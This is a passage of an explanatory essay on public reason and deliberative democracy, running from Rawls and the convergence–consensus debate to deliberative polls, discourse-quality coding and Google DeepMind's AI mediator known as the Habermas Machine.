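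But the driver can do this only if he notices the suggestion, and the slogan may still make people cheer after he has refuted it. A town couldn't get rid of associations by sticking to neutral words either, if Beaver and Stanley are right that no words are neutral. "Sexual harassment" has associations too, and its inventors chose it partly for them, but its users said what they thought followed from it, in court and in front of people who disagreed. People who used "super-predator," by contrast, did not have to argue for its suggestion that some children were beyond help.

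### Chatbots and the words for one's own needs

Some philosophers worry about how AI chatbots, which generate text by continuing patterns learned from enormous amounts of writing, might affect a community's vocabulary. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, starts from Habermas's view that people interpret their needs in words they share with others, rather than discovering them just by looking inward, and that those words must be open to criticism. The philosopher Charles Taylor adds that people use such words to judge their own desires, for instance as generous or petty.

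Suppose the shopkeeper tells a chatbot that she lies awake over the street closure, and it answers sympathetically about coping with change and building resilience. She could have called her trouble a grievance and taken it to the council. If she adopts the chatbot's words, she may look for ways to sleep better instead, even though nobody has lied to her or argued that the closure is fair.

A friend might have said the same. But Monti argues that a friend lives in the same world as the shopkeeper, may come to see the matter differently as they talk, and can question her own way of speaking. If the shopkeeper objects, a chatbot can produce an apology or a reason, but in Monti's view nothing it says rests on experience of a shared world, and it cannot revise the rules its developers have set. In Brandom's terms, the shopkeeper hears what sounds like an assertion but has trouble finding anyone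 who has taken on the commitment that comes with it. She might hold the company responsible, though it is not part of the conversation.

Monti describes the danger as a linguistic form of "value capture", an idea he takes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Value capture happens when someone with rich or half-formed values adopts a ready-made statement of them from her surroundings and lets it dominate her decisions. A person who wants to be healthy may buy a step counter and end up caring about steps. Chatbots could capture values more subtly because they adapt their wording to each user. Monti thinks companies or governments that control the wording could dominate the public, meaning they would be able to interfere arbitrarily in people's choices. Users would have no say in which terms the developers favoured or filtered out.

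Monti's argument shows how this could happen, but he does not measure whether anyone's vocabulary or opinions have changed. The studies he cites examine what chatbots produce, and several found that the values chatbots express are erratic and shift with the language and context of a question. That makes it less likely that chatbots are already pushing everyone towards one vocabulary, although developers could still steer them deliberately. To find an effect on people, researchers would have to compare how users and non-users speak or write without a chatbot's help, preferably before and after the users start using one. Counting fashionable words in published text is not enough, because an author may have pasted in a word she would never use herself. A narrower vocabulary would not prove that opinions had narrowed, since people can disagree fiercely while using the same words.

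### Will reasonable people converge?

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) recommend doing without what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that if enough people discussed their values for long enough under good conditions, they can be expected to end up agreeing. They are criticizing a way of thinking about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". On such a view, present disagreements are largely mistakes that better thinking would remove.

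Leibo and colleagues reply that many disagreements have outlasted education, information and time to think. People cannot always settle disagreements with better evidence, because communities differ about what counts as evidence. Some rely on experiment, others on sacred texts or the wisdom of elders. People also learn their society's rules without learning which ones cooperation depends on and which are arbitrary, because breaking either kind brings the same disapproval. Anyone who claims to know what everyone would agree to can treat those who still object as irrational. Mouffe makes a similar point about consensus.

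Leibo and colleagues prefer the philosopher Richard Rorty's picture of moral progress as sewing a large quilt out of different patches. Courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold the patches together, even when people disagree about why these deserve respect. For AI, Leibo and colleagues want systems that identify the setting they are in, adapt to the norms of the community using them, keep learning from its approval and disapproval, and are accountable to many overlapping authorities. An assistant for comedy writers could then make jokes that would be unacceptable from one that handles printer support calls.

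Persistent disagreement is good evidence about what to expect in practice, but it does not refute the axiom, because nobody has ever discussed anything under ideal conditions. For the same reason, the axiom's supporters cannot point to a case where it succeeded. Leibo and colleagues also weaken their case by rejecting the distinction between fact and opinion, even for claims we would ordinarily call facts, and then allowing that better information can settle some disputes. They need to allow something like this, because whether the children pass the shop after eight does not depend on the customs of the street.

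Habermas's account of argument survives most of this criticism, because people can assume that reasons could bring agreement without predicting that they will. The mother and the shopkeeper can each hope to convince the other about access, learn something from trying, and still plan for a vote because they expect to fail.

Carmita Wood's case shows a problem with adapting AI to each community. In 1974 the professor's laboratory was a community with its own norms, and an assistant that had learned them from what senior members approved and disapproved of might have told Wood that he was only being friendly. Leibo and colleagues would limit local norms by "broader societal constraints", but the wider society did not yet have a word for what he was doing. The women who coined one came from several workplaces and had to argue against the customs of all of them.

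## When discussion ends in a law that binds everyone

Courts now enforce the law on sexual harassment against employers who never accepted the arguments for it. With every law, legislators discuss a proposal and end the discussion by voting, and officials then impose the result on people who were not persuaded. If free assent matters, those people may fairly ask why they have to obey.

Public reason requires laws to rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, even if some of them do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places this idea between two other accounts of why a law binds people. One relies on citizens' consent, which most of them never gave. The other holds that a law binds people when it is right, which does little to justify the law to someone who thinks it is wrong.

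### Rawls's principle of legitimacy

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of this requirement. He thought that people in a free society will always disagree about religion, morality and how to live, even if they reason carefully. He called their different outlooks comprehensive doctrines. Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, asks how people who disagree so deeply can share the power to make laws. His principle of legitimacy sets two conditions for anyone who uses that power:

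- She sincerely believes that the reasons she would give for her decision, if she had to state them as an official, are sufficient.
- She reasonably thinks that other citizens might also reasonably accept those reasons.

Others must be able to accept the reasons for a law as free and equal citizens, not because someone has manipulated them or holds power over them. Understanding the reasons isn't enough. Geneva burned the theologian Michael Servetus for heresy in 1553. Rawls remarks that Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted him burned, but Servetus could not reasonably have accepted those reasons.

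Reasons count as public if they belong to a "political conception of justice", which is a set of principles for society's main institutions that people can defend without relying on any comprehensive doctrine. Equal liberty and fair opportunity qualify, but scripture alone does not, and neither does a secular philosophy of the good life. Rawls excludes Mill's ideal of individuality, for example, because many religious citizens reject it. He also excludes both a philosopher's argument that homosexuality is degrading and a preacher's argument that it is sinful.

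The rule covers judges, officials and candidates for office. Other citizens should ask themselves what laws they would support if they were legislators, and should hold officials to the rule. It does not cover what people say in churches, universities or newspapers. Rawls regards it as only a moral duty, because a law enforcing it would violate freedom of speech. His "proviso" lets people give religious reasons at any time, even in official debate, as long as they also give sufficient public reasons for the same conclusion "in due course".

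Rawls thinks a majority's decision binds the minority too if officials and citizens all follow the rule. Those who lose may prefer another law, but they can see that the others voted for reasons that free and equal citizens could accept.

### A ban on Sunday trading

Suppose a parliament is debating a bill to fine shops that open on Sundays. One member supports it because she believes God commanded a day of rest. An atheist can follow her argument but has no reason to accept its premise, and a Jewish citizen may accept the commandment but keep it on Saturday. If hers is the only reason for the ban, the bill fails Rawls's test.

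Another member, who used to work in a shop, says that shop assistants who refuse Sunday shifts may lose their jobs, and that a day off is worth much less to them if their children and friends are free on a different day. People of any religion or none can weigh this argument, so it is the right kind of reason. It supports a common day off but doesn't show that the day should be Sunday. He could add that schools and most offices already close on Sundays. That custom has a religious origin, but an atheist can recognise it as a fact and plan around it.

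If a law closed all shops on Sundays, a Jewish baker who already closes on Saturdays would lose two days' trade each week while his competitors lost one. He can object in public terms by asking for equal religious liberty. Parliament could meet his objection by letting him open on Sundays if he closes on Saturdays.

A third member quotes the commandment and then gives the argument about shop assistants, which the proviso allows. She needs an independent public reason for the same conclusion, but, as *Religion in the Public Square* (2007) points out, she does not have to translate her faith into secular language. She may quote scripture as freely as Martin Luther King quoted the Hebrew prophets. But she must also believe that the public reason is sufficient. Suppose she learned that nearly all shop assistants wanted Sunday shifts for the extra pay. If she still supported the ban and could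 give no other public reason for it, she would be relying on the commandment. Other people could not easily tell, and Rawls can only ask her to act in good faith.

Rawls applied his rule only to the constitution and matters of basic justice, so members might say they may vote on shop hours on religious grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Kent Greenawalt's doubt that anyone can draw this line clearly, since almost every law affects someone's rights or resources. The baker's complaint supports Greenawalt, because it turns a question about shop hours into one about religious liberty.

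### Sharing a reason or having one each

People might also support the ban for entirely different reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be enough to justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states a general principle that covers both sides of the dispute:

A coercive law is justified to a public if and only if each member of that public has sufficient reason to endorse it. Different members may have different reasons.

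On the consensus view, these must be reasons that everyone can share, or at least assess by common standards. Habermas wanted the same reasons to convince everyone, which seems to be the strictest form of this view. Rawls allows citizens to rely on different reasons as long as all of them are public. On the convergence view, which Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier defend, each person's reason may come from her own religion or philosophy. People can then agree on a law for different reasons, as two people can agree to swap apples for bananas because each wants what the other has.

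Convergence theorists still require a reason to be *intelligible*, meaning others can see that it supports the law by the standards of the person who holds it. Consensus theorists require more. Some ask for an *accessible* reason, which supports the law for that person by standards everyone shares. Others ask for a *shareable* reason, which supports the law for everyone by those shared standards. The commandment is intelligible to an atheist who knows what Christians believe, but it isn't accessible to him.

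The choice between the two views can change the verdict on the Sunday ban in either direction.

| What citizens think of the ban | Consensus | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a sufficient reason for it, but only from his or her own religion or philosophy | Fails | Passes |
| All accept that the shop assistants' need for a common day off is a sufficient reason | Passes | Passes |
| All but one accept that reason, and his philosophy forbids any limit on contracts between adults | Can pass, because his philosophy is not a public reason | Fails |

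Convergence thus admits more reasons both for and against a law. Because one citizen's undefeated objection can block a law, convergence may permit fewer laws overall. *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification* (Boettcher, 2017) criticises the underlying presumption that the state should do nothing if a law fails the test. If parliament lets shops open on Sundays, a shop assistant may have to work that day or lose her job. Some citizens can intelligibly call that coercion too, so they could object to having no law just as others object to the ban.

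Gaus replies to such worries by saying that people often prefer a rule they dislike to no rule at all. That is plausible for property or traffic, where having no rule would be a disaster. It is less helpful for Sunday trading, since many people could live happily without a rule.

Jonathan Quong complains that convergence lets people offer one another reasons they think are bad. An atheist trade unionist might tell a churchgoer that her own commandment requires rest for servants as well as masters. Rawls calls this conjecture and allows it if the unionist tells her that he does not share her premise. Then he has not deceived her, and she may support the ban as freely as anyone else.

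Differing reasons cause more trouble after the law has passed. Suppose a court has to decide whether the ban covers a website whose warehouse runs on Sundays without staff. If parliament wanted to give workers a common day off, the website may be exempt. If it wanted to honour the Sabbath, the website probably is not. Citizens who agreed on the ban for different reasons may find that they disagree about the website. A shared public reason gives the court a basis for deciding, which is a good practical argument for the consensus view.

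### Why the losers might accept a vote

Even if all members of parliament give public reasons, they may still disagree about whether the shop assistants' need for a common day off outweighs the shopkeepers' losses, and they will eventually have to vote.

The American philosopher Joshua Cohen included voting in his ideal procedure for democratic decisions. Free and equal participants give reasons for and against proposals and try to find reasons that persuade everyone. If they can't, they decide by majority. In *Deliberative democracy*, Peter quotes Cohen's starting idea of an association that justifies its terms "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". Cohen concluded that a decision is legitimate exactly when equals could freely agree to it on the basis of reasons.

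Real discussions can approach this ideal only under certain conditions. *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) lists free expression and association, no gross inequalities of power, and no easy way for one side to escape the result. A company that can move its investment abroad at almost no cost has little reason to discuss working hours with its employees on equal terms. Rawls similarly wanted public funding for elections, to free discussion from "the curse of money".

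In *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas observes that laws are backed by penalties but are also supposed to deserve people's respect. A shopkeeper may close on Sunday because she fears the fine or because she thinks the law deserves her respect. He holds that laws are legitimate only if all citizens could assent to them in a discussion that itself has a legal framework, which adapts his principle (D) to law. Lawmaking also includes practical choices and compromises between interests, and he judges the compromises by whether the bargaining was fair. He regards a majority vote as a pause in a continuing argument. Because a decision is due, the majority's view becomes law for now, but the minority can keep trying to change the majority's mind.

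In *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, Lafont asks whether deliberation and democracy are compatible. Deliberation is supposed to produce good decisions, while democracy requires the agreement of the people who must live with them. A committee of experts might do better than the public if only good decisions mattered, and people might reach agreement without any discussion if that were the only goal.

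Lafont answers the case for experts by comparing them to doctors. A doctor may know far more than her patient about an operation, but she still needs his permission, because he takes the risk and nobody else can give permission for him. Experts on shop hours likewise have no right to decide for everyone just because they know more. Under what Lafont calls mutual justifiability, citizens should look for the best decision among those they can justify to one another. Public discussion helps them do this by exposing mistakes and showing which proposals people can accept for good reasons.

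This also gives the minority a reason to accept a vote. On Lafont's account, the vote shows who currently has the burden of proof. A shopkeeper who opposes the Sunday ban can see that her side did not convince most people by the time a decision was due. She can accept that the ban is in force without thinking it is right, or even that majorities are usually right. In return, she must have a real chance to contest it later. If she finds an argument that persuades the others, they should repeal it. Lafont does not give her a veto, because the strength of the reasons should decide the matter, not who holds them.

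Lafont admits that the majority has not convinced the shopkeeper either, but she argues that both sides can still accept the procedures for voting and challenging the result, even if they disagree about how well the procedures worked on a particular occasion. This reconciles law with free assent persuasively but only to a limited extent, because the shopkeeper freely assents to a way of making decisions while merely complying with what this decision requires of her.

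Her reason to comply also depends on how the others reached their view. If they voted out of habit, or gave the traders thirty seconds to speak, the result is weak evidence of how strong her arguments were. A group that loses every vote has even less reason to trust the procedure. Lafont regards permanent minorities as incompatible with the deliberative ideal, and accepts that temporary veto rights might help correct the conditions that produce them.

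### Is coercion what needs justifying?

Most theorists of public reason say that laws need a justification everyone can accept because laws coerce people. Bird (2014), in *Coercion and public justification*, disagrees. He grants that coercion needs a justification strong enough to overcome a presumption against it. But a justification could be strong enough without being acceptable to every reasonable citizen from her own point of view. He thinks this further requirement comes from democratic citizens' joint authorship of their laws.

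Bird imagines a state that runs a voluntary lottery and spends the profits promoting one view of the good life through optional courses, research grants and public monuments. Citizens who reject that view could still object that the state is promoting it in their name. If their objection is sound, coercion can't be the only reason a state must justify its actions to its citizens.

Boettcher replies with a similar case. A neighbourhood association holds a weekly games night and, for religious reasons that most residents share, spends the profits on youth programmes that challenge traditional gender roles. Some residents resent having their neighbourhood known for this. They have the same kind of complaint as Bird's citizens, but few people would say the association owes them a justification they can accept.

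Boettcher says the state differs from the association in three ways: people cannot easily avoid belonging to it, no higher authority can overrule it, and it works through a legal system that relies on force. He distinguishes two accounts of coercion to show that it is present even when nobody feels threatened. Wertheimer understands coercion as pressure from a wrongful threat. Scott Anderson understands it as enforcement, in which a powerful agent uses enforceable constraints to determine what others will do.

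The pressure account suits a court deciding whether to excuse someone who acted under threat, but it is hard to apply to justified coercion, such as a police officer's threat to shoot a gunman. It also depends too much on how individuals respond. Boettcher describes a ruthless man named Anton who breaks the law whatever the penalty. The threat of prison does not move him, but the state plainly coerces him when it locks him up. At the other extreme, some people would happily pay more than they owe in tax. On the enforcement account, the state coerces them too, because it would make them pay if they changed their minds. On the same account, the ban coerces a devout grocer who would never open on Sunday anyway.

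This explains how coercion can be part of the background to Bird's lottery even though the lottery forces nobody to do anything, but it doesn't show that the citizens are complaining about coercion. They might object mainly because they cannot leave the state that acts in their name. Boettcher answers that we do not choose our families either, and families do not usually owe their members a public justification. The comparison is weak, because a family does not claim to act for its members as equal citizens. Bird seems right about what the citizens resent, while Boettcher explains well why they can demand more from a state than from a club.

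### Does public reason fail its own test?

Public reason requires political rules to be acceptable to all reasonable citizens, but many citizens who seem reasonable reject that requirement, so it appears not to meet its own standard. Bajaj (2017), in *Self-defeat and the foundations of public reason*, attributes this objection to Joseph Raz, Steven Wall, Allen Buchanan and David Enoch, among others.

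David Estlund replies that a suitable version of the principle can pass its own test. The easiest way to ensure this is to count people as reasonable only if they accept the principle, but then passing the test proves very little. Gaus, Vallier and Bajaj argue instead that the principle does not have to pass, because it applies to coercive laws and is itself a moral standard for judging laws, not a law.

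The second reply removes the contradiction, but it gives a critic no reason to adopt the principle. A churchgoer may still complain that she has lost her Sunday law because of a philosophical theory she rejects. Other ways of settling disagreement, including majority rule, have the same difficulty. Supporters of public reason must therefore defend it as a controversial moral view about how citizens should treat one another, not as a neutral standard.

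### An idealised public

If a law needed the agreement of all citizens as they are, would-be murderers could block the law against murder. Most theorists therefore consider what people would accept if they were reasonable, were better informed or thought more carefully. Rawls's reasonable citizens offer one another fair terms and keep to them. They also recognise that honest people disagree because evidence is mixed, concepts are vague and experience differs.

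Nicholas Wolterstorff objects that it is patronising to coerce a real person because an improved version of her would agree. Christopher Eberle adds that theorists build their own values into the improvements. Gaus tries to answer these objections by idealising less. He asks what a person would be justified in believing after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning that starts from her own commitments.

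Suppose a shopkeeper opposes the Sunday ban only because she has misread the bill and thinks it covers Saturdays too. If she would support it once corrected, that support is recognisably her own. But if a theorist also has to remove her belief that people should be free to work whenever they like, it is no longer clear that she is the person who agrees. Moderate idealisation is better for this reason, though it makes agreement harder to find. A fair-minded anarchist might think carefully, accept that others reasonably disagree with him, and still object to every law.

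Van Schoelandt (2014), in *Justification, coercion, and the place of public reason*, considers people who reject liberal rights. If the state needed reasons they could accept, it could not legitimately use force to protect anyone from them. His epigraph is the philosopher Burton Dreben's blunt answer to such people, "You shoot him." Rawls's theory does not require their acceptance. Under it, a state may stop a man from keeping slaves for reasons that reasonable citizens accept, even if he rejects them. This seems right, but the state should then admit that it is forcing him and not claim that he has agreed.

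### Deep convictions

Religious critics say that the rule of public reason sets believers' duties as citizens against their faith. A churchgoer who thinks God's law comes before everything else cannot easily put it aside when she votes. Some add that the rule favours secular citizens, who are less likely to notice it.

Rawls can answer part of this. The churchgoer may say what she believes in any debate, and the rule restricts secular philosophies as much as religious ones. He also sees advantages in hearing people's deeper convictions. When citizens argue about public money for church schools, for instance, each side may suspect the other of disloyalty to the constitution, and they can reassure each other by explaining how their beliefs support it. He thinks the abolitionists and the civil rights movement met the proviso, despite the religious roots of their arguments, because their doctrines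 supported basic constitutional values.

The churchgoer still carries a burden, because on fundamental questions she may state her religious reason but may not rely on it alone. Rawls also asks believers to give up for good any hope of changing the constitution to make their religion dominant, even if their numbers are falling. He did not want a truce like the one between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when each side tolerated the other only because it could not win. These terms exclude some people, as Mouffe warns every consensus does.

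Rawls asks this of believers because he thinks no other arrangement fairly protects their own freedom along with everyone else's. The churchgoer can test this by imagining that another religion has won a majority and wants to set her day of rest. If she would object, she has some reason to accept the same limit on her own church. Convergence theorists would allow her more than Rawls does, since they would count the commandment as a reason for the Sunday ban. But they would also count her neighbour's religious objection, which could be enough on its own to block the ban.

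## Organised deliberation, with human and AI mediators

Theorists of public reason ask which laws citizens could accept if they were well informed and thought carefully. Most citizens have little reason to put in that effort. A shopkeeper who spends a week studying a national bill on Sunday trading still has only one vote among millions, and she talks about politics mostly with people who agree with her. Researchers and governments have tried to address these problems by bringing small samples of the public together, giving them time and information, and asking them what they think.

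Some of these meetings have to produce a joint recommendation. A citizens' jury does this with up to two dozen members. A citizens' assembly is larger, and British Columbia's had about 160 members. A deliberative poll doesn't require a group decision.

### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the method. If a town used it for the proposal to close the main street to cars, the steps would be these:

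1. The organisers draw a random sample of residents and, if they can, recruit a control group.
2. Everyone in both groups fills in a questionnaire, rating the closure from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).
3. The sample receives a briefing with the best arguments on each side. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the closure has checked it for accuracy and balance.
4. The organisers assign the sample at random to groups of about a dozen. Each group has a moderator, who makes sure it covers the arguments on both sides and gives no hint of her own opinion.
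5. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and the whole sample hears the answers.
6. Everyone fills in the questionnaire again in confidence. The control group does so too, without having seen the briefing or joined a discussion.

There is no show of hands, so the shopkeeper doesn't have to announce her verdict in front of her neighbours. The control group shows how much opinion would have changed anyway, for instance because of a report in the local paper.

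The briefing alone does not seem to be enough. Fishkin and colleagues cite studies that tested the parts separately and found little or no change among people who only received information.

### America in One Room

America in One Room, the best-known American deliberative poll, took place in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries. It brought together a random sample of registered voters, 523 of whom completed the weekend, and compared them with a control group of 844. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13.

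Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the questionnaire's 47 proposals as extremely polarised, because most Republicans and most Democrats with an opinion took opposite sides and at least 15 per cent of each party chose the strongest possible answer. Average ratings for six of these 26 proposals changed as follows.

| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after | Distance between them |
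|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.30, 2.39 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.24, 6.15 | 7.16, 8.56 | 2.92, 2.41 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act ("Obamacare") | 7.52, 5.72 | 1.87, 1.84 | 5.65, 3.88 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.26, 2.57 | 8.31, 6.34 | 5.05, 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 2.68, 1.35 | 6.82, 3.51 | 4.14, 2.16 |
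| Green New Deal | 3.50, 2.96 | 8.10, 7.94 | 4.59, 4.98 |

On refugees, Republicans moved a long way towards the Democrats, who moved further in the direction they already favoured. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent. Democrats gave up some of their own side's expensive ideas. Their support for the savings bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent, although one of their party's presidential candidates had made it central to his campaign. Democrats worried about the national debt, and about setting one minimum wage for places with very different living costs.

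Fishkin and colleagues report that the parties ended up closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and for 20 the change was statistically significant compared with the control group. When their figures are averaged over all 26, the distance falls from about 3.9 points before the weekend to 3.0 after it. That is a large change for four days, but about three-quarters of the distance remained.

People also came to feel warmer towards the other party. On a 0-to-100 "feeling thermometer", Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed.

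Participants who began with the most extreme answers also became more moderate. Some of this would happen in any repeated survey, since a person who starts at 10 can't move up. But on all 26 proposals, these participants moved significantly more than people in the control group who faced the same limit.

### What remained a year later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed up with both groups in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*. They combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but had risen back to 4.01 by July 2020. When participants were compared with the control group, the effect on opinions appeared to have vanished. Their warmer feelings towards the other party had also largely faded.

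Fishkin and colleagues do not think this defeats the purpose of a poll, which is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is a fair answer if the poll only advises a council. But if the council closes the street because of the poll, some participants may oppose the closure again by the time the council issues the first fines.

Participants' voting intentions are harder to explain. In October 2020, 59.5 per cent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent for Donald Trump, a difference of 28 points. In the control group the difference was under 4 points. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Ten months after the weekend, participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group, knew more about who controlled Congress, and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to.

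The 28 points overstate the effect, because the participants were already somewhat more liberal and more educated than the other group before the weekend. Fishkin and colleagues allowed for this by predicting each participant's vote from earlier answers, and they still found more Biden voters than expected, mostly among people with middling scores. So the weekend probably did affect some votes. But a civic awakening better explains why someone votes at all than why she prefers one candidate, and it is odd that her vote would change if her opinions on the issues had mostly changed back.

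### When discussion makes people more extreme

Discussion can also drive people apart. Like-minded people who talk together tend to end up with a more extreme version of the opinion they began with, which Sunstein called the "law of group polarization". Suppose ten traders who oppose the street closure meet to discuss it. Each knows two or three arguments against it, and by the end of the evening they all know a dozen, but nobody has offered one in its favour. A trader who had only mild doubts also notices that the others feel more strongly, and she may move towards their view to stay in good standing.

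In 2005 David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this in Colorado. They put liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs into separate small groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the liberals were generally more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even when they answered in private. Members of the same group also differed less from one another than before.

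The tendency is weaker than the word "law" implies. In a Finnish experiment by Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä, like-minded groups that discussed immigration with a moderator and rules for discussion did not become more extreme.

A deliberative poll counters both causes Sunstein identified. The briefing, the experts and the mix of people in each group supply the arguments that the traders at the butcher's never heard. The confidential questionnaire makes it easier to disagree with the group. Fishkin and colleagues add that people reason more carefully when they expect to explain themselves to others and think their views will matter. Otherwise they tend to look for support for what they already believe.

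America in One Room used all these features together, so it cannot show which of them produced its results. The Finnish result suggests that moderation and rules help even without mixed groups, and the studies of briefing alone suggest that people need to discuss information as well as receive it. A town with little money could at least hand out the best arguments on each side and let people answer in private, which few public meetings do.

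### Scoring a discussion

A change of opinion doesn't prove that anyone heard a good argument. To study the discussion itself, Marco Steenbergen, André Bächtiger, Markus Spörndli and Jürg Steiner published the Discourse Quality Index in 2003. Coders read a transcript and score each passage in which a speaker says what people should or should not do. They record:

- whether anyone interrupts the speaker
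- how fully she justifies her demand
- whether she appeals to the interests of one group or to the common good
- how much respect she shows for the people a proposal would help, for other speakers' demands and for objections to her own
- whether she only defends her position or also suggests a compromise

A speaker who says "We can't close the street, it's a disgrace" would get the lowest score for justification. "We can't close the street before eight, because the florist's flowers arrive at half past seven and she would have nothing to sell" would score higher, because it connects the demand to a reason. A speaker who gives two complete justifications gets the top score.

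The index is based on Habermas's theory but leaves out sincerity, because coders cannot tell whether speakers mean what they say. It does not measure truth either. A speaker who defends the closure with two well-explained findings from a survey he made up could get full marks for justification.

It is hard to find out how often the better argument wins, because researchers would first need to know which argument was better. Steiner (2012) explains in *Force of better argument in deliberation* that deliberative theorists think people can discover this only by discussing the question as equals.

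Researchers can test the narrower question of whether people change their minds more often when speakers justify what they say. Marlène Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues applied an updated version of the index to EuroPolis, a 2009 deliberative poll of citizens from across the European Union. Participants changed their opinions more often when discussions contained more reasoned justification. This is some evidence that reasons changed their minds, though not that the best reasons did. The study also found that working-class participants were less likely to contribute at a high standard, which fits Sanders's worry about who does well in deliberation.

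Coding transcripts by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, Frey, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) compared several openly available models and used the one that best balanced accuracy and cost to code 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on the social network X. They looked for reasoning and civility, and for the storytelling and emotion that Young wanted to count as contributions. They report that models can identify these features reliably, even though they are often implicit and some are rare.

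Public figures were mostly civil, reasoned and constructive in the comments. Other users were ruder and angrier, but they also joked more and replied to one another more. A single score would hide this difference, since the best-behaved writers interacted less. Frey and colleagues suggest that such measurements could show where a debate needs someone to step in. That seems safer than using them to decide whose comments deserve an answer, because a comment written in halting sentences may make a better point than its score reflects.

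### The Habermas Machine

A deliberative poll needs moderators, a venue and several days. Online platforms such as Polis reach far more people. Participants vote on one another's short statements, and the platform groups participants who vote alike. This shows where a population agrees, but participants mostly react to statements without working out a new one together.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tried to automate that step. Working mainly at Google DeepMind, they built a system that writes a statement for a divided group to endorse, and named it the Habermas Machine. It works like a mediator who sees each side privately and then proposes terms:

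1. About five people each spend five minutes writing down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts sixteen possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several winners.
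5. The members rank these statements themselves, and each writes a criticism of the one that comes top.
6. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account. The members rank these, then choose between the best original statement and the best revision.

To combine the rankings, the system compares the statements two at a time. Suppose there are three drafts about the main street. Draft A would close it to cars, draft B would keep vans out only while children walk to school, and draft C would leave it open and pay for a warden. The smaller model predicts these rankings:

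| Members | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|
| Mother, tenant | A, B, C |
| Shopkeeper, van driver | C, B, A |
| Florist | B, C, A |

If only first choices counted, A and C would tie with two each and B would come last with one. But three of the five prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B wins. Sometimes no draft beats all the others, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method, which Tessler and colleagues used, then decides by how strong the victories were. It also prevents several nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

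### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the system in 2023 on people in the United Kingdom, with 5,734 participants across the project. In one experiment, they formed 75 groups of six and made one person in each group the mediator, who earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human mediator's 44 per cent.

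The machine's lead was modest, and the human mediators it was compared with had some training but were not professionals. The groups could not criticise and revise either the machine's or the mediators' statements. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, although Tessler and colleagues still found more agreement with them after controlling for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the members' opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

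The criticisms seem to have been useful. In three sets of groups, members chose the revised statement over the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. They might have done so just because they had put in more work by then, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some of the new drafts ignored the criticisms. Members preferred the drafts that used the criticisms.

Tessler and colleagues also tested whether the process changed opinions, by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's. A group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average rose by about eight points after people used the machine. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. But in about 60 per cent of rounds people said their view had stayed the same, and in 30 per cent that it had moved closer to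 the group's.

There was no such rise among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. But where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, an exploratory analysis found a similar movement towards agreement. This suggests that mediation by either a person or a computer brought people together. The experiments do not show that the machine works better than conversation, because none of them included a group that simply talked the question over.

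Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the machine's statements reflected only the majority's views. They estimated how much each side had contributed to a statement, using software that places a text on a scale from agreement to disagreement with a proposal. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the original statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones, so criticism gave them more influence over the wording. Even so, opinions overall moved towards the majority. The majority grew in about 30 per cent of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

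Someone in the minority might welcome both results, thinking that the others had listened to her and that some people on her side had heard good reasons to change their minds. Or she might think that a generous paragraph about her objections made it easier for people to abandon them. The figures fit either explanation. But Tessler and colleagues found that groups shown more majority-leaning statements were no more likely to move towards the majority, which counts against the idea that repetition alone persuaded people.

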